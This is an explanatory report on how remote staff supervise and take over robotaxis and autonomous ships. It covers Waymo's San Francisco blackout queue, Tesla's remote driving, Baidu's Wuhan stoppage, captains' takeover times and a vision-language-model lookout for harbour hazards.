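At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, another empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue of traffic and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling in the opposite direction at 27 km/h, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which describes the crash, was also still preliminary in September.

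No remote agent was involved until after the impact. At 27 km/h, or 7.6 metres per second, a car would travel almost 14 metres before a remote braking command reached it, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a link delay of 0.3 seconds. A child who runs out from between two vehicles usually comes into view when the car is closer than that. Only the car could have braked in time, and the NTSB has to determine whether it should have been going more slowly past a line of stopped cars outside a school. The speed limit there was 40 km/h, but a 24 km/h zone had ended only about 12 metres before the crash site.

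After the collision, the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. An agent in Novi called the emergency services and only later, after the girl had walked clear, gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Keeping the car still by default until a person decided it could move would have helped in San Francisco. Comparing the two incidents is not a fair test of the two companies' software, though, because the girl never ended up underneath the car.

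### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's robotaxi service sometimes lets remote staff steer the car, rather than only advise it. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, summarises the crash reports Tesla has filed with NHTSA. In one crash, a Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. A remote operator took over, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at about 3 km/h.

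This was the first report in which Tesla named a remote operator as the driver in that field of NHTSA's form. Remote staff had also intervened in two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, which a search of that field alone would have missed. Three cases are far too few to show whether remote driving is dangerous, particularly when the number of kilometres Tesla's staff drive remotely is unknown.

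The Houston crash suggests that remote driving has weaknesses other than delay. At 3 km/h, a car moves less than a metre per second. With 0.3 seconds of link delay and a driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it would travel about 1.6 metres before braking began, then stop almost at once. An operator who saw the stump from three metres away had ample time to stop.

The operator more likely did not see the stump or misjudged where it was. A stump in grass is low and may fall below a camera's view or blend into the background. A remote driver also cannot lean over to look past the bonnet or feel the car tilt. It is unclear from the published summary which of these mattered, or whether the operator was trying to turn the car round or had misjudged the edge of the road.

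The crash was harmless because the car was moving slowly. A low speed limit is an obvious safeguard for remote driving, since it gives the operator more time to act and reduces the damage if they make a mistake. But it also limits where remote driving is useful, because a car moving at walking pace can get out of a dead end but cannot safely leave the middle lane of a motorway.

### Answering a question compared with steering a car

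Companies and news reports often use "remote operator" for both jobs, but they fail in different ways.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Answers a question or suggests a route | Steers, brakes and accelerates |
| What drives the car | Its own software | The person |
| Effect of link delay | Small if the car is stationary | Added to every reaction |
| Most likely human error | A wrong answer, or a right answer to an outdated picture | A late or misjudged movement |
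| Who can catch the error | The car's software, if it is allowed to disagree | The car's emergency braking, if it stays on |
| Example | Austin school bus | Houston tree stump |

A remote assistant can easily make a dangerous mistake, because one word can set a car of about two tonnes in motion, and the assistant may already be dealing with another car when the first one acts on it. An answer can also go out of date. If the assistant takes 20 seconds to confirm that a school bus has no signals showing, the driver may have put the stop arms out in the meantime. The car should therefore check the scene again before acting on an answer, and discard the answer if something has changed.

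A remote driver can see a mistake as it happens and correct it if the picture is good enough and arrives soon enough, so a single bad decision is less final than it is for a remote assistant. But the driver also has to get hundreds of small decisions right in a row, each with a restricted view and a lag.

The two jobs also differ when the connection fails. A stationary car waiting for an answer keeps waiting, but a car being steered remotely loses its driver, so its software must detect the failure within a fraction of a second and either brake or take over the driving.

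## Too many requests for help at once: Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi that stops to wait for an answer from remote staff normally holds up one lane briefly. On 20 December 2025, so many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco sent requests for help at once that the remote staff could not keep up, and cars stood at junctions until someone answered.

The blackout began with a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E. Fortune reported that the outage cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went out across a large area.

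### From dark signals to a suspended service

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it may go, and it does not move until an agent replies. Waymo (2026) gave its timeline of the blackout in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. SFMTA filed the city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), for itself and the police, fire and emergency management departments.

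| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars cross the dark junctions without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
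| 5:14 p.m. | Ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about another Waymo car, which is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
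| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and the backlog probably contributed. The backlog cannot have caused the obstruction at the substation, though, because the car there was in the way almost three hours before requests surged.

By the evening, cars were waiting for agents, and the city's emergency dispatchers were waiting on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. The average call lasted five minutes, but one lasted 53, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. The company had had a warning six months earlier, on 8 June, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

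### How many cars stalled?

The published figures look inconsistent because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day | Includes crossings with and without a request for help |
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. | They were not all there at once |
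| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help | One car could stop several times |
| 63 | Cars that someone had to retrieve by hand | Includes some parked out of the way of traffic |
| 42 | Separate incidents that people reported to the city, with a location | Six on the previous Saturday |

The figure of 7,000 comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published a few days after the blackout. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported the 63 retrievals in its summary of a city hearing. That number fits Waymo's statement that over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars; 829 cars made about two long stops each on average.

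Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, that would be fewer than one for every four crossings. But the two-minute threshold leaves out a lot. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) objected in its filing that a much shorter stop can cause a long tailback when the lights are out. The alliance represents drivers who compete with Waymo, but the objection is sound.

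Waymo and the city also disagree about how often first responders moved the cars. Waymo knows of two cars that they moved, while the city documented at least four incidents and believes it missed many more because its staff had more urgent things to do than keep records. The city also recorded seven incidents in which Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes.

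### How a queue gets out of hand

Each of these requests was easy to handle, since an agent only had to look at a junction and confirm that the car could cross. The agents lost control of the situation because the requests arrived all at once.

Suppose that *c* agents each handle *m* requests a minute, and that cars send λ requests a minute. The agents can answer at most *cm* a minute, so once requests exceed that number, the backlog changes each minute by

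$$\lambda-cm.$$

In this invented example, a company has 600 cars in a city and 10 agents who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, which makes 10 requests a minute and keeps the agents busy half the time.

Erlang C, a standard call-centre formula, gives the chance that a caller has to wait. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies it to remote operators. With these 10 agents, a car has about a 4% chance of waiting, so nearly every car gets help immediately and the company appears to have staff to spare.

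Then the power fails, and each car needs confirmation every 20 minutes of driving. The 600 cars send 30 requests a minute, and the backlog at first grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, more than 120 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits over six minutes for an answer.

The backlog does not grow forever, because a car that is already waiting cannot send another request. If *N* cars each drive for *T* minutes between requests, the time from request to answer settles at

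$$W=\frac{N}{cm}-T=\frac{600}{20}-20=10\ \text{minutes.}$$

At that point 200 cars, a third of the fleet, are standing still at any moment.

| Change | Requests per minute if no car has to wait | Answers per minute | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 10 minutes |
| 2 more agents | 30 | 24 | 5 minutes |
| 8 more agents | 30 | 36 | About 34 seconds |
| Cars ask half as often | 15 | 20 | About 34 seconds |
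| One answer about a dark signal serves five cars | 14 | 20 | About 32 seconds |

The last row assumes that 20 of the 30 requests concern dark signals and the other 10 are the usual ones. Reusing answers works better than hiring eight agents and costs far less, since the extra agents would have little to do on a normal day. But if an agent wrongly cleared a junction, the reused answer would send five cars through it. An agent in Michigan has already made this kind of mistake with one car, wrongly clearing it to pass a school bus in Austin.

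The formula for normal days assumes that cars request help independently of one another, which does not hold in a blackout. Suppose the company's cars send no requests for ten minutes and then 100 at once. The average is still 10 a minute, half of what the agents can handle, but the last car waits five minutes for an answer. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies remote support centres that receive requests in batches and finds that batches have a pronounced effect on performance. Its main example is a single car that sends many questions at once, but it notes that batches can also arise in other ways.

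Goodall estimates that if every car in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If all of those needed a remote driver at the same time, the whole country's operators would be too few to help them.

### Waymo's staffing

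In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for about 3,000 robotaxis, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

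Those 70 include the Event Response Team, which works only in the United States and deals with crashes and the emergency services. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped car. The team's size may have mattered more to the ambulance crew than the total of 70, but Waymo has not published it.

The agents' distance from the cars was not the bottleneck. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay at 0.15 seconds for agents in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad, a trivial difference when a car waits minutes for help.

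A shortage of agents may not have been the whole problem either. If cars had asked for help at every one of the 7,000 dark signals, and the requests had been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., about 11 would have arrived each minute. Seventy agents could have kept up as long as each request took less than six and a half minutes. If half of the requests had come within a single hour, the agents would still have had 72 seconds for each. This estimate is rough because the staffing figure dates from two months later, the same agents served other cities, and some cars may have asked more than once. Still, it suggests that answers took a long time, that few agents were free to help San Francisco, or that Waymo managed the queue badly.

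Waymo could settle the question but has released little of the relevant data. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how the company refused to give the number of stoppages at a regulator's conference in January 2026. Waymo published the figure three weeks later. At the city hearing on 2 March, its representatives declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote operators to cars, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. Anyone could already calculate the worldwide ratio from figures Waymo had published in February. The number of agents available to San Francisco that evening, the number of requests and the response times remain unknown.

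Other companies are no more open. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) records that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate whether a company has enough remote staff.

### A failure of management

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many robotaxis needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems.

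Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend the service after requests surged. In the invented example, that is long enough for the backlog to reach more than 90% of its maximum. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers said they waited because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's forecasts of when power would return proved too optimistic. The first is a good reason to let trips finish, but it does not justify starting new ones.

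Suspending the service does not end the requests for help, because cars returning to a depot still have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. That may be one reason reports to the city peaked after 6 p.m. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. This was sensible but would have worked better an hour earlier.

Koopman is right about the management, but the software also contributed. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. A rule that takes up a few seconds of an agent's time when 50 cars follow it can overwhelm the agents when 800 do. Waymo should have noticed this before the blackout, since the number of requests in a citywide power cut is fairly easy to simulate.

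### Managing the fleet as one system

Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on the law of automated driving, suspected a problem with the queue before Waymo published its explanation. He wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies in this industry often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that a poor system can make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

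Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When five are lined up at a dark junction, the fourth might ask for help first. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, that car gets an answer it can't use, because three cars are still in front of it. By the time it reaches the junction, the traffic has changed and it may have to ask again, which takes up more of the agents' time.

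An agent who could see all five cars on one map would clear the front one first, and might release the whole line with a single decision. The agent could also use the map to help a car that is blocking an ambulance before one on a quiet street. Smith argues that this is difficult when a company treats each car as independent. However, a system that coordinates hundreds of cars can make a mistake with all of them at once.

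Some of Waymo's fixes follow this logic. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there need to ask for help less often. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product manager, told the hearing that at dark traffic lights in a regional outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, a system for prioritizing problems, and more training for hotline staff.

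These changes should prevent the same problem from happening again. They would help less in an earthquake, because the cars might need help with rubble, flooded streets or police officers waving them the wrong way, and no single instruction would cover all of these. The fix for dark signals also depends on a working link to the cars. The outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its two written accounts, Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention the networks, so it is unclear how much the lost coverage mattered.

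Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, want companies whose fleets pass a certain size to meet extra permit conditions that require them to show they can handle large-scale failures (Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025)).

### When stopping is not safe

A self-driving car usually stops when its software cannot determine how to proceed, on the assumption that a stationary car does little harm. Whether this is true depends on where the car stops, for how long, and how many others stop too. A robotaxi stopped at the kerb is harmless, but one stopped in the middle of Grant Avenue held up a fire crew. When dozens stop across a district, an emergency driver may have no clear street to turn into.

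Several companies told Markey's office that if a car cannot reach its remote staff in time, it will seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. The office pointed out in its report that this assumes the car can pull over without help. Many of the cars in San Francisco did not pull over because they had been programmed to keep waiting for an answer.

Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably a better label than Level 4 for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. On that view, some of the cars at San Francisco's junctions were Level 3 cars with nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

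A time limit on waiting for an agent would help. After, say, 30 seconds without an answer, the car could turn off or pull over at the first safe space, or cross as it would at any four-way stop. Crossing without confirmation also has risks. The taxi drivers' filing quotes onlookers who said they saw Waymo cars drive through dark junctions without stopping. These comments come from an online forum and are weak evidence, but they are a reason to prefer pulling over when there is room.

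When Waymo cannot deal with its stalled cars, the emergency services end up doing it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained at the hearing that her colleagues had become default roadside assistance for Waymo. This also happens outside blackouts. In Austin, an officer had to leave the response to a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo car, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

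### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

Three months after the blackout, a large part of another robotaxi fleet stopped on the roads of Wuhan in one evening. The stoppages began at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 and affected cars run by Apollo Go, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters quoted a traffic officer as saying that 100 or more were affected. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, although there were some minor collisions.

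Many of the cars had passengers. One man told Bloomberg that his car stopped on an expressway, where he could not safely get out. He needed more than a dozen calls over half an hour to reach customer service, which told him to stay inside. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car away. He had been stuck for nearly two hours (*Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

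The cause is still uncertain. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and were programmed to stop where they were. This fits what customer service told another passenger, that there was a network fault. But Baidu had not published an explanation by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had returned to a few outlying districts.

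If the Phoenix account is right, the two failures need different remedies. Waymo's cars mostly had a link to agents who were too busy, so more agents or fewer requests would have helped. More agents would not have helped cars in Wuhan that could not reach anyone. In both cities, one fault affected many cars at once, and customer service or the hotline meant for emergencies was overwhelmed too.

China responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*), then lifted the suspension in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to carry out a reasonable strategy by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This would cover what happened in both Wuhan and San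 Francisco, unless regulators count stopping in the middle of an expressway as reasonable.

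## Taking control of a ship from elsewhere

When a robotaxi stopped on an expressway in Wuhan, the police could send someone to drive it away. Nobody can quickly reach a ship at sea, so whoever takes over must already be on board or control it through a link from shore.

Merchant ships already have a routine for calling in someone who has not been watching. An officer of the watch runs the ship while the master sleeps, eats or does paperwork, and calls the master to the bridge when a situation goes beyond the officer's experience. An autonomous ship would need much the same routine, with the automation calling a person.

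### What captains remember about being called

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland used this routine as a stand-in for an autonomous ship, reasoning that from the master's point of view, the ship has been running itself until the call comes. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), they developed an online questionnaire with experienced officers and sent it out through shipping companies and seafarers' associations. Forty-seven master mariners, who hold the licence needed to command a large ship, replied. Of these, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

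The captains estimated how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their answers averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The researchers then asked about two particular emergency calls:

| | Most recent call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to arrive and understand | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
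| Average time available | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Officer's handover | Effective in 32 cases, partly in 5 | Effective in 27 cases, partly in 9, ineffective in 1 |
| Bridge alarms | No help in 9 cases | Effective in 18 cases, partly in 8, ineffective in 11 |

The captains took about as long to respond whether they had ten minutes or eight. The researchers suspect that an officer in trouble has no time to explain how urgent things are, so captains always come as fast as they can and judge the urgency when they arrive. The captains' experience made no difference to the times they gave.

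The figures for alarms are the most worrying for autonomous ships. In the most stressful calls, the officer's explanation failed in one case out of 37 and the alarms failed in 11. A master who finds the alarms useless can ask the officer what is going on, but on a ship with no officer, the master would have only the alarms and displays, at least at first.

No captain listed fire among the usual reasons for being called, but several named it when asked about their most stressful call. If the designers of those alarms asked captains only about common problems, they would leave out fire.

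### The calls that an average leaves out

In the most stressful calls, the average captain needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available. But the slowest captains said they need ten minutes in an emergency, and nine of the 47 said they need five.

The time available also varies. An average of 8.1 minutes could come from nine calls that each allow 8.8 minutes and a tenth that allows only 1.8. A captain who always took 3.1 minutes would be early for the nine and too late for the tenth, but neither average would show this. Something like this happened on *Manawanui*. Its captain reached the bridge 83 seconds after the first report of lost steering, in much less time than the captains in the survey say they need, but was still too late.

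Wróbel and colleagues take 18 knots (about 9.3 metres per second) as a representative speed for a fast merchant ship. At that speed, a ship covers 0.9 nautical miles (1.7 km) in three minutes, 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km) in five, and 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) in ten.

All these times come from memory, and people remember frightening events badly. The sample is small and self-selected, and only 37 captains answered every question. It probably also leaves out some of the worst cases, since captains who lost their ships may be reluctant to answer a survey about it. The most important limitation is that these were crewed ships, and the times include getting out of bed or climbing the stairs. An operator at a desk on shore doesn't have to reach the bridge, but also can't look out of its windows, feel the deck move or get an explanation from the officer there. The survey cannot show whether the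 time saved matters more than the lost information.

### Why a ship's time budget differs from a car's

A ship needs so much room to turn or stop that a large part of the distance to a hazard is already spoken for when the alarm sounds. If the hazard is at distance *d*, the ship closes on it at speed *v*, and the manoeuvre must begin at distance *m* or earlier, the time budget is

$$T_{budget}=\frac{d-m}{v}.$$

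Suppose a container ship is travelling at 18 knots when its automation raises an alarm three nautical miles (5,556 metres) from a shoal. In this example, which uses invented distances from here on, the ship can turn clear if the rudder goes over at least 1,000 metres before the shoal, but it needs 3,000 metres to stop. If the hazard is instead an oncoming ship at the same speed, the distance between them shrinks twice as fast, so the turn must begin while they are still 2,000 metres apart.

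| Hazard and remedy | Time budget | Master ready after 3 minutes | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoal, turn away | 8.2 minutes | In time | In time | Too late |
| Shoal, stop | 4.6 minutes | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Oncoming ship, turn away | 3.2 minutes | In time by 12 seconds | Too late | Too late |

An alarm at the same distance can therefore leave the captain either eight minutes or three. Under a fixed rule, such as an alarm three miles before any hazard, a captain who reacts slowly would have enough time to respond to the shoal but not to the ship.

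In the example of the remotely driven car, an extra half-second of link delay turned a safe stop into a crash. The container ship moves less than five metres in half a second, which hardly matters when it has more than a kilometre to spare. It runs out of time because minutes pass before anyone understands the problem. Link delay becomes important again in a harbour, where a quay or another vessel may be only a few metres away.

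A ship's slow response also makes it harder to tell whether a command has worked. A driver feels the car brake almost at once, but a large ship ordered to turn may barely change heading for some time. Until it does, a slow response looks much like no response. The officer of the watch on *Manawanui* lost more than a minute this way. A remote operator, who cannot feel the ship move, has even more need of an alarm that sounds when the rudder or thrusters do not respond to an order.

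### Supervising vessels from a desk

Taking over a ship is slow compared with taking over a car, even when the operator has no stairs to climb. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shyshova and colleagues (2024) ran some of the first takeover experiments on highly automated inland vessels and found that takeovers of more than 20 seconds can be expected even in simplified scenarios. The drivers in Liang and colleagues' review averaged less than three seconds. Wróbel and colleagues point out that published figures of around 20 seconds assume the person is already in the control room.

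A simulator experiment tested what happens when an operator has even less time than that, or more vessels to watch. Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, recruited 32 people, some of them navigators and some of them video gamers, and varied five things:

| Factor | Settings | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
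| Background | Gamer or navigator | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, although it affected boredom |
| Vessels to supervise | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse without it |

Each operator dealt with two emergencies. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the operator had to spot the problem and take control without being asked.

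The result for monitoring time is surprising, given Bainbridge's warning that people stop paying attention after about half an hour, but 30 minutes only just reaches that limit and a real shift lasts for hours. Everyone got the handover first, so any difference between the two emergencies could be due to practice. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, and there were only 32 participants. The experiment therefore shows the average effect of each factor better than the effect of a particular combination, such as the one that worries shipowners and regulators most (three vessels, 20 seconds and no decision support).

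Plans for remote operations centres go well beyond three vessels per operator. In MUNIN, a research project on unmanned ships that ran from 2013 to 2015, the plan was for one operator to watch six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complicated waters and probably only one during mooring. Thomas Porathe, who took part in the project, describes these plans in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (2023).

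On quiet days, one operator might be able to manage six ships. If each ship needed ten minutes of attention once a day at a random time, the operator would be busy with another ship for only about 3.5% of new alarms. But ships on the same route can meet the same storm or fishing fleet within minutes of one another, just as Waymo's cars all met dark traffic lights on the same afternoon.

Porathe thinks an officer who is already following events on the bridge might need seconds to answer a request from the automation, while an operator who has been busy with another vessel more likely needs minutes. He proposes "operator readiness levels", which would give the automation a maximum response time for each part of an operator's shift so that it could ask for help early enough. The idea is sensible, but it requires measured response times for each level, including the slow ones, and the experiments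 so far are too small to provide them.

At the end of 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Most remote operations centres still assign one operator to each vessel.

### Twenty minutes between checks on Lake Erie

A single vessel can also be poorly supervised. On 10 August 2024, a pleasure boat nearly 14 metres long ran into a small uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie, about six miles off Monroe, Michigan. The research vessel belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's ocean and weather agency, and was monitoring toxic algae. It jammed in the boat's propeller, and one person had a minor injury.

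*NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the NTSB's October 2026 findings on a collision involving an uncrewed vessel. The vessel was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it returned to preset points whenever it drifted more than 46 metres away. Its software could not assess nearby traffic or steer to avoid it. A remote pilot was monitoring the vessel from shore, but the board called this monitoring passive and insufficient. Neither the software nor the pilot provided a proper lookout.

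NOAA said that someone checked the vessel remotely every 20 minutes, according to Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns*. A boat doing 20 knots covers more than 12 kilometres in that time. If an approaching boat is in view for five minutes before it hits, only one approach in four coincides with a check, and the pilot still has to notice the boat and move the vessel. Faster reactions could not prevent the other three collisions, because the pilot would not be checking the vessel while the boat was in view.

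The vessel was also hard for others to avoid. Only about 30 centimetres of its hull showed above the water, and it had no horn. It was broadcasting its position over the automatic identification system (AIS), which ships use to share their positions by radio, but the pleasure boat's operator was not monitoring AIS.

The board recommended that NOAA match its remote monitoring to each vessel's level of autonomy, surroundings and mode of operation. This is the right approach, because checks every 20 minutes might be enough for a vessel that can avoid traffic by itself but were useless for one that could only return to its assigned position. The board also asked the Coast Guard to write national standards for uncrewed vessels, since no national standards covered how visible these vessels must be or how well they must avoid collisions.

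### When the call gets no answer

The remote operator may also be unreachable. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland waterways and found 11 main areas of risk, including total loss of the data connection, which it considered critical. It concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Keeping an operator aboard removes much of the saving that remote operation is meant to bring, but the reasoning is hard to fault because a vessel on a river is never far from the bank.

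Evidence about the links themselves is limited. Ships near the coast often use mobile networks and fall back on satellites. Steel cranes, dry docks, moving vessels and many other users make radio communication difficult in harbours. Bokern (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, found a lack of real-world trial data on how 4G and 5G links perform there during remote operation. Researchers therefore cannot yet say how often a harbour link delays the video, or for how long, even though delays of a fraction of a second matter most in harbours.

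Porathe accepts that some requests for help will go unanswered, so the automation must always have a plan of its own. His proposed alarm screen would show the operator the type of hazard, the weather around the ship, the automation's analysis and the manoeuvre it intends to make. A pie chart would count down the time until the ship made that manoeuvre by itself, and the operator could choose a different one with a click. If the operator responded too late, the ship would already be carrying out a reasonable manoeuvre. The screen is only a concept, and it depends on the automation having assessed the hazard correctly.

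Automatic protection can also create an emergency. Porathe gives the example of the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which was carrying 1,373 passengers and crew past an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast on 23 March 2019, in winds of around 50 knots. Its diesel generators were low on lubricating oil, and as the oil sloshed about in the waves, a safety function shut the generators down to prevent damage. The ship lost all propulsion and drifted towards the rocks. When the engine crew restarted the generators after about half an hour, the ship was roughly its own length from grounding.

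Porathe, who wrote before the final accident report came out, argues that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown. Sheltered water was half an hour away. Deferring is risky, because running an engine without enough oil may wreck it and cause the same blackout a little later. But the master was in a much better position than the engine's designers to decide whether to take that risk.

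### A cautious manoeuvre between alert and override

If the operator needs 20 seconds or several minutes, the ship has to do something safe in the meantime. Ordinary collision-avoidance software works from positions, speeds and rules. It does not know that a blue and white flag on a buoy means that divers may be underwater, or that a burning boat deserves a wide berth. Christensen and colleagues proposed filling the gap with a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together. Their system, *Semantic Lookout*, works as follows:

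1. A fast monitor raises an alert when the camera shows something outside the ship's normal experience.
2. Software marks the water in the camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on it, clear of anything else in view. Option zero is to hold position.
3. The model looks at the numbered paths, briefly describes the hazard and picks one option.
4. The vessel follows that path at one knot until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears.

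If the model returns no answer or an invalid one, the vessel holds its position. The model cannot create its own route or change the voyage plan, which keeps the system within the limits of the IMO's draft code for autonomous ships.

The researchers tested whether models understood 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They added the fires and signs to real photographs with an AI image editor. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against human-written descriptions. A version of GPT-5 got the best score, 0.87, but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Models released since then may well be better and faster.

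Poor answers were most common for small, subtle hazards. Of the answers about diver's flags, 64% fell into the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 30% of those about people in the water and only 1% of those about fires. Missing a diver's flag or a person in the water can be fatal, so the average score makes the answers look safer than they are.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. For each scene, at least 11 people marked the options they found acceptable, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them marked it.

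| Method | Scenes with an acceptable choice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort, majority of three answers) | 68% | 52 to 80% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 35 to 65% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 31 to 60% |

The model did better than the simple rules, but the intervals overlap. In about a third of the scenes, it chose something the raters had not agreed was acceptable. It also took 16 seconds.

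A third test simulated the chosen paths in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire, whereas a vessel that kept its course would have been 4.3 metres closer. One scene, with a gain of 19.5 metres, accounts for more than half of the 3.5-metre average. The average gain in the other nine was about 1.7 metres, a small improvement over staying put.

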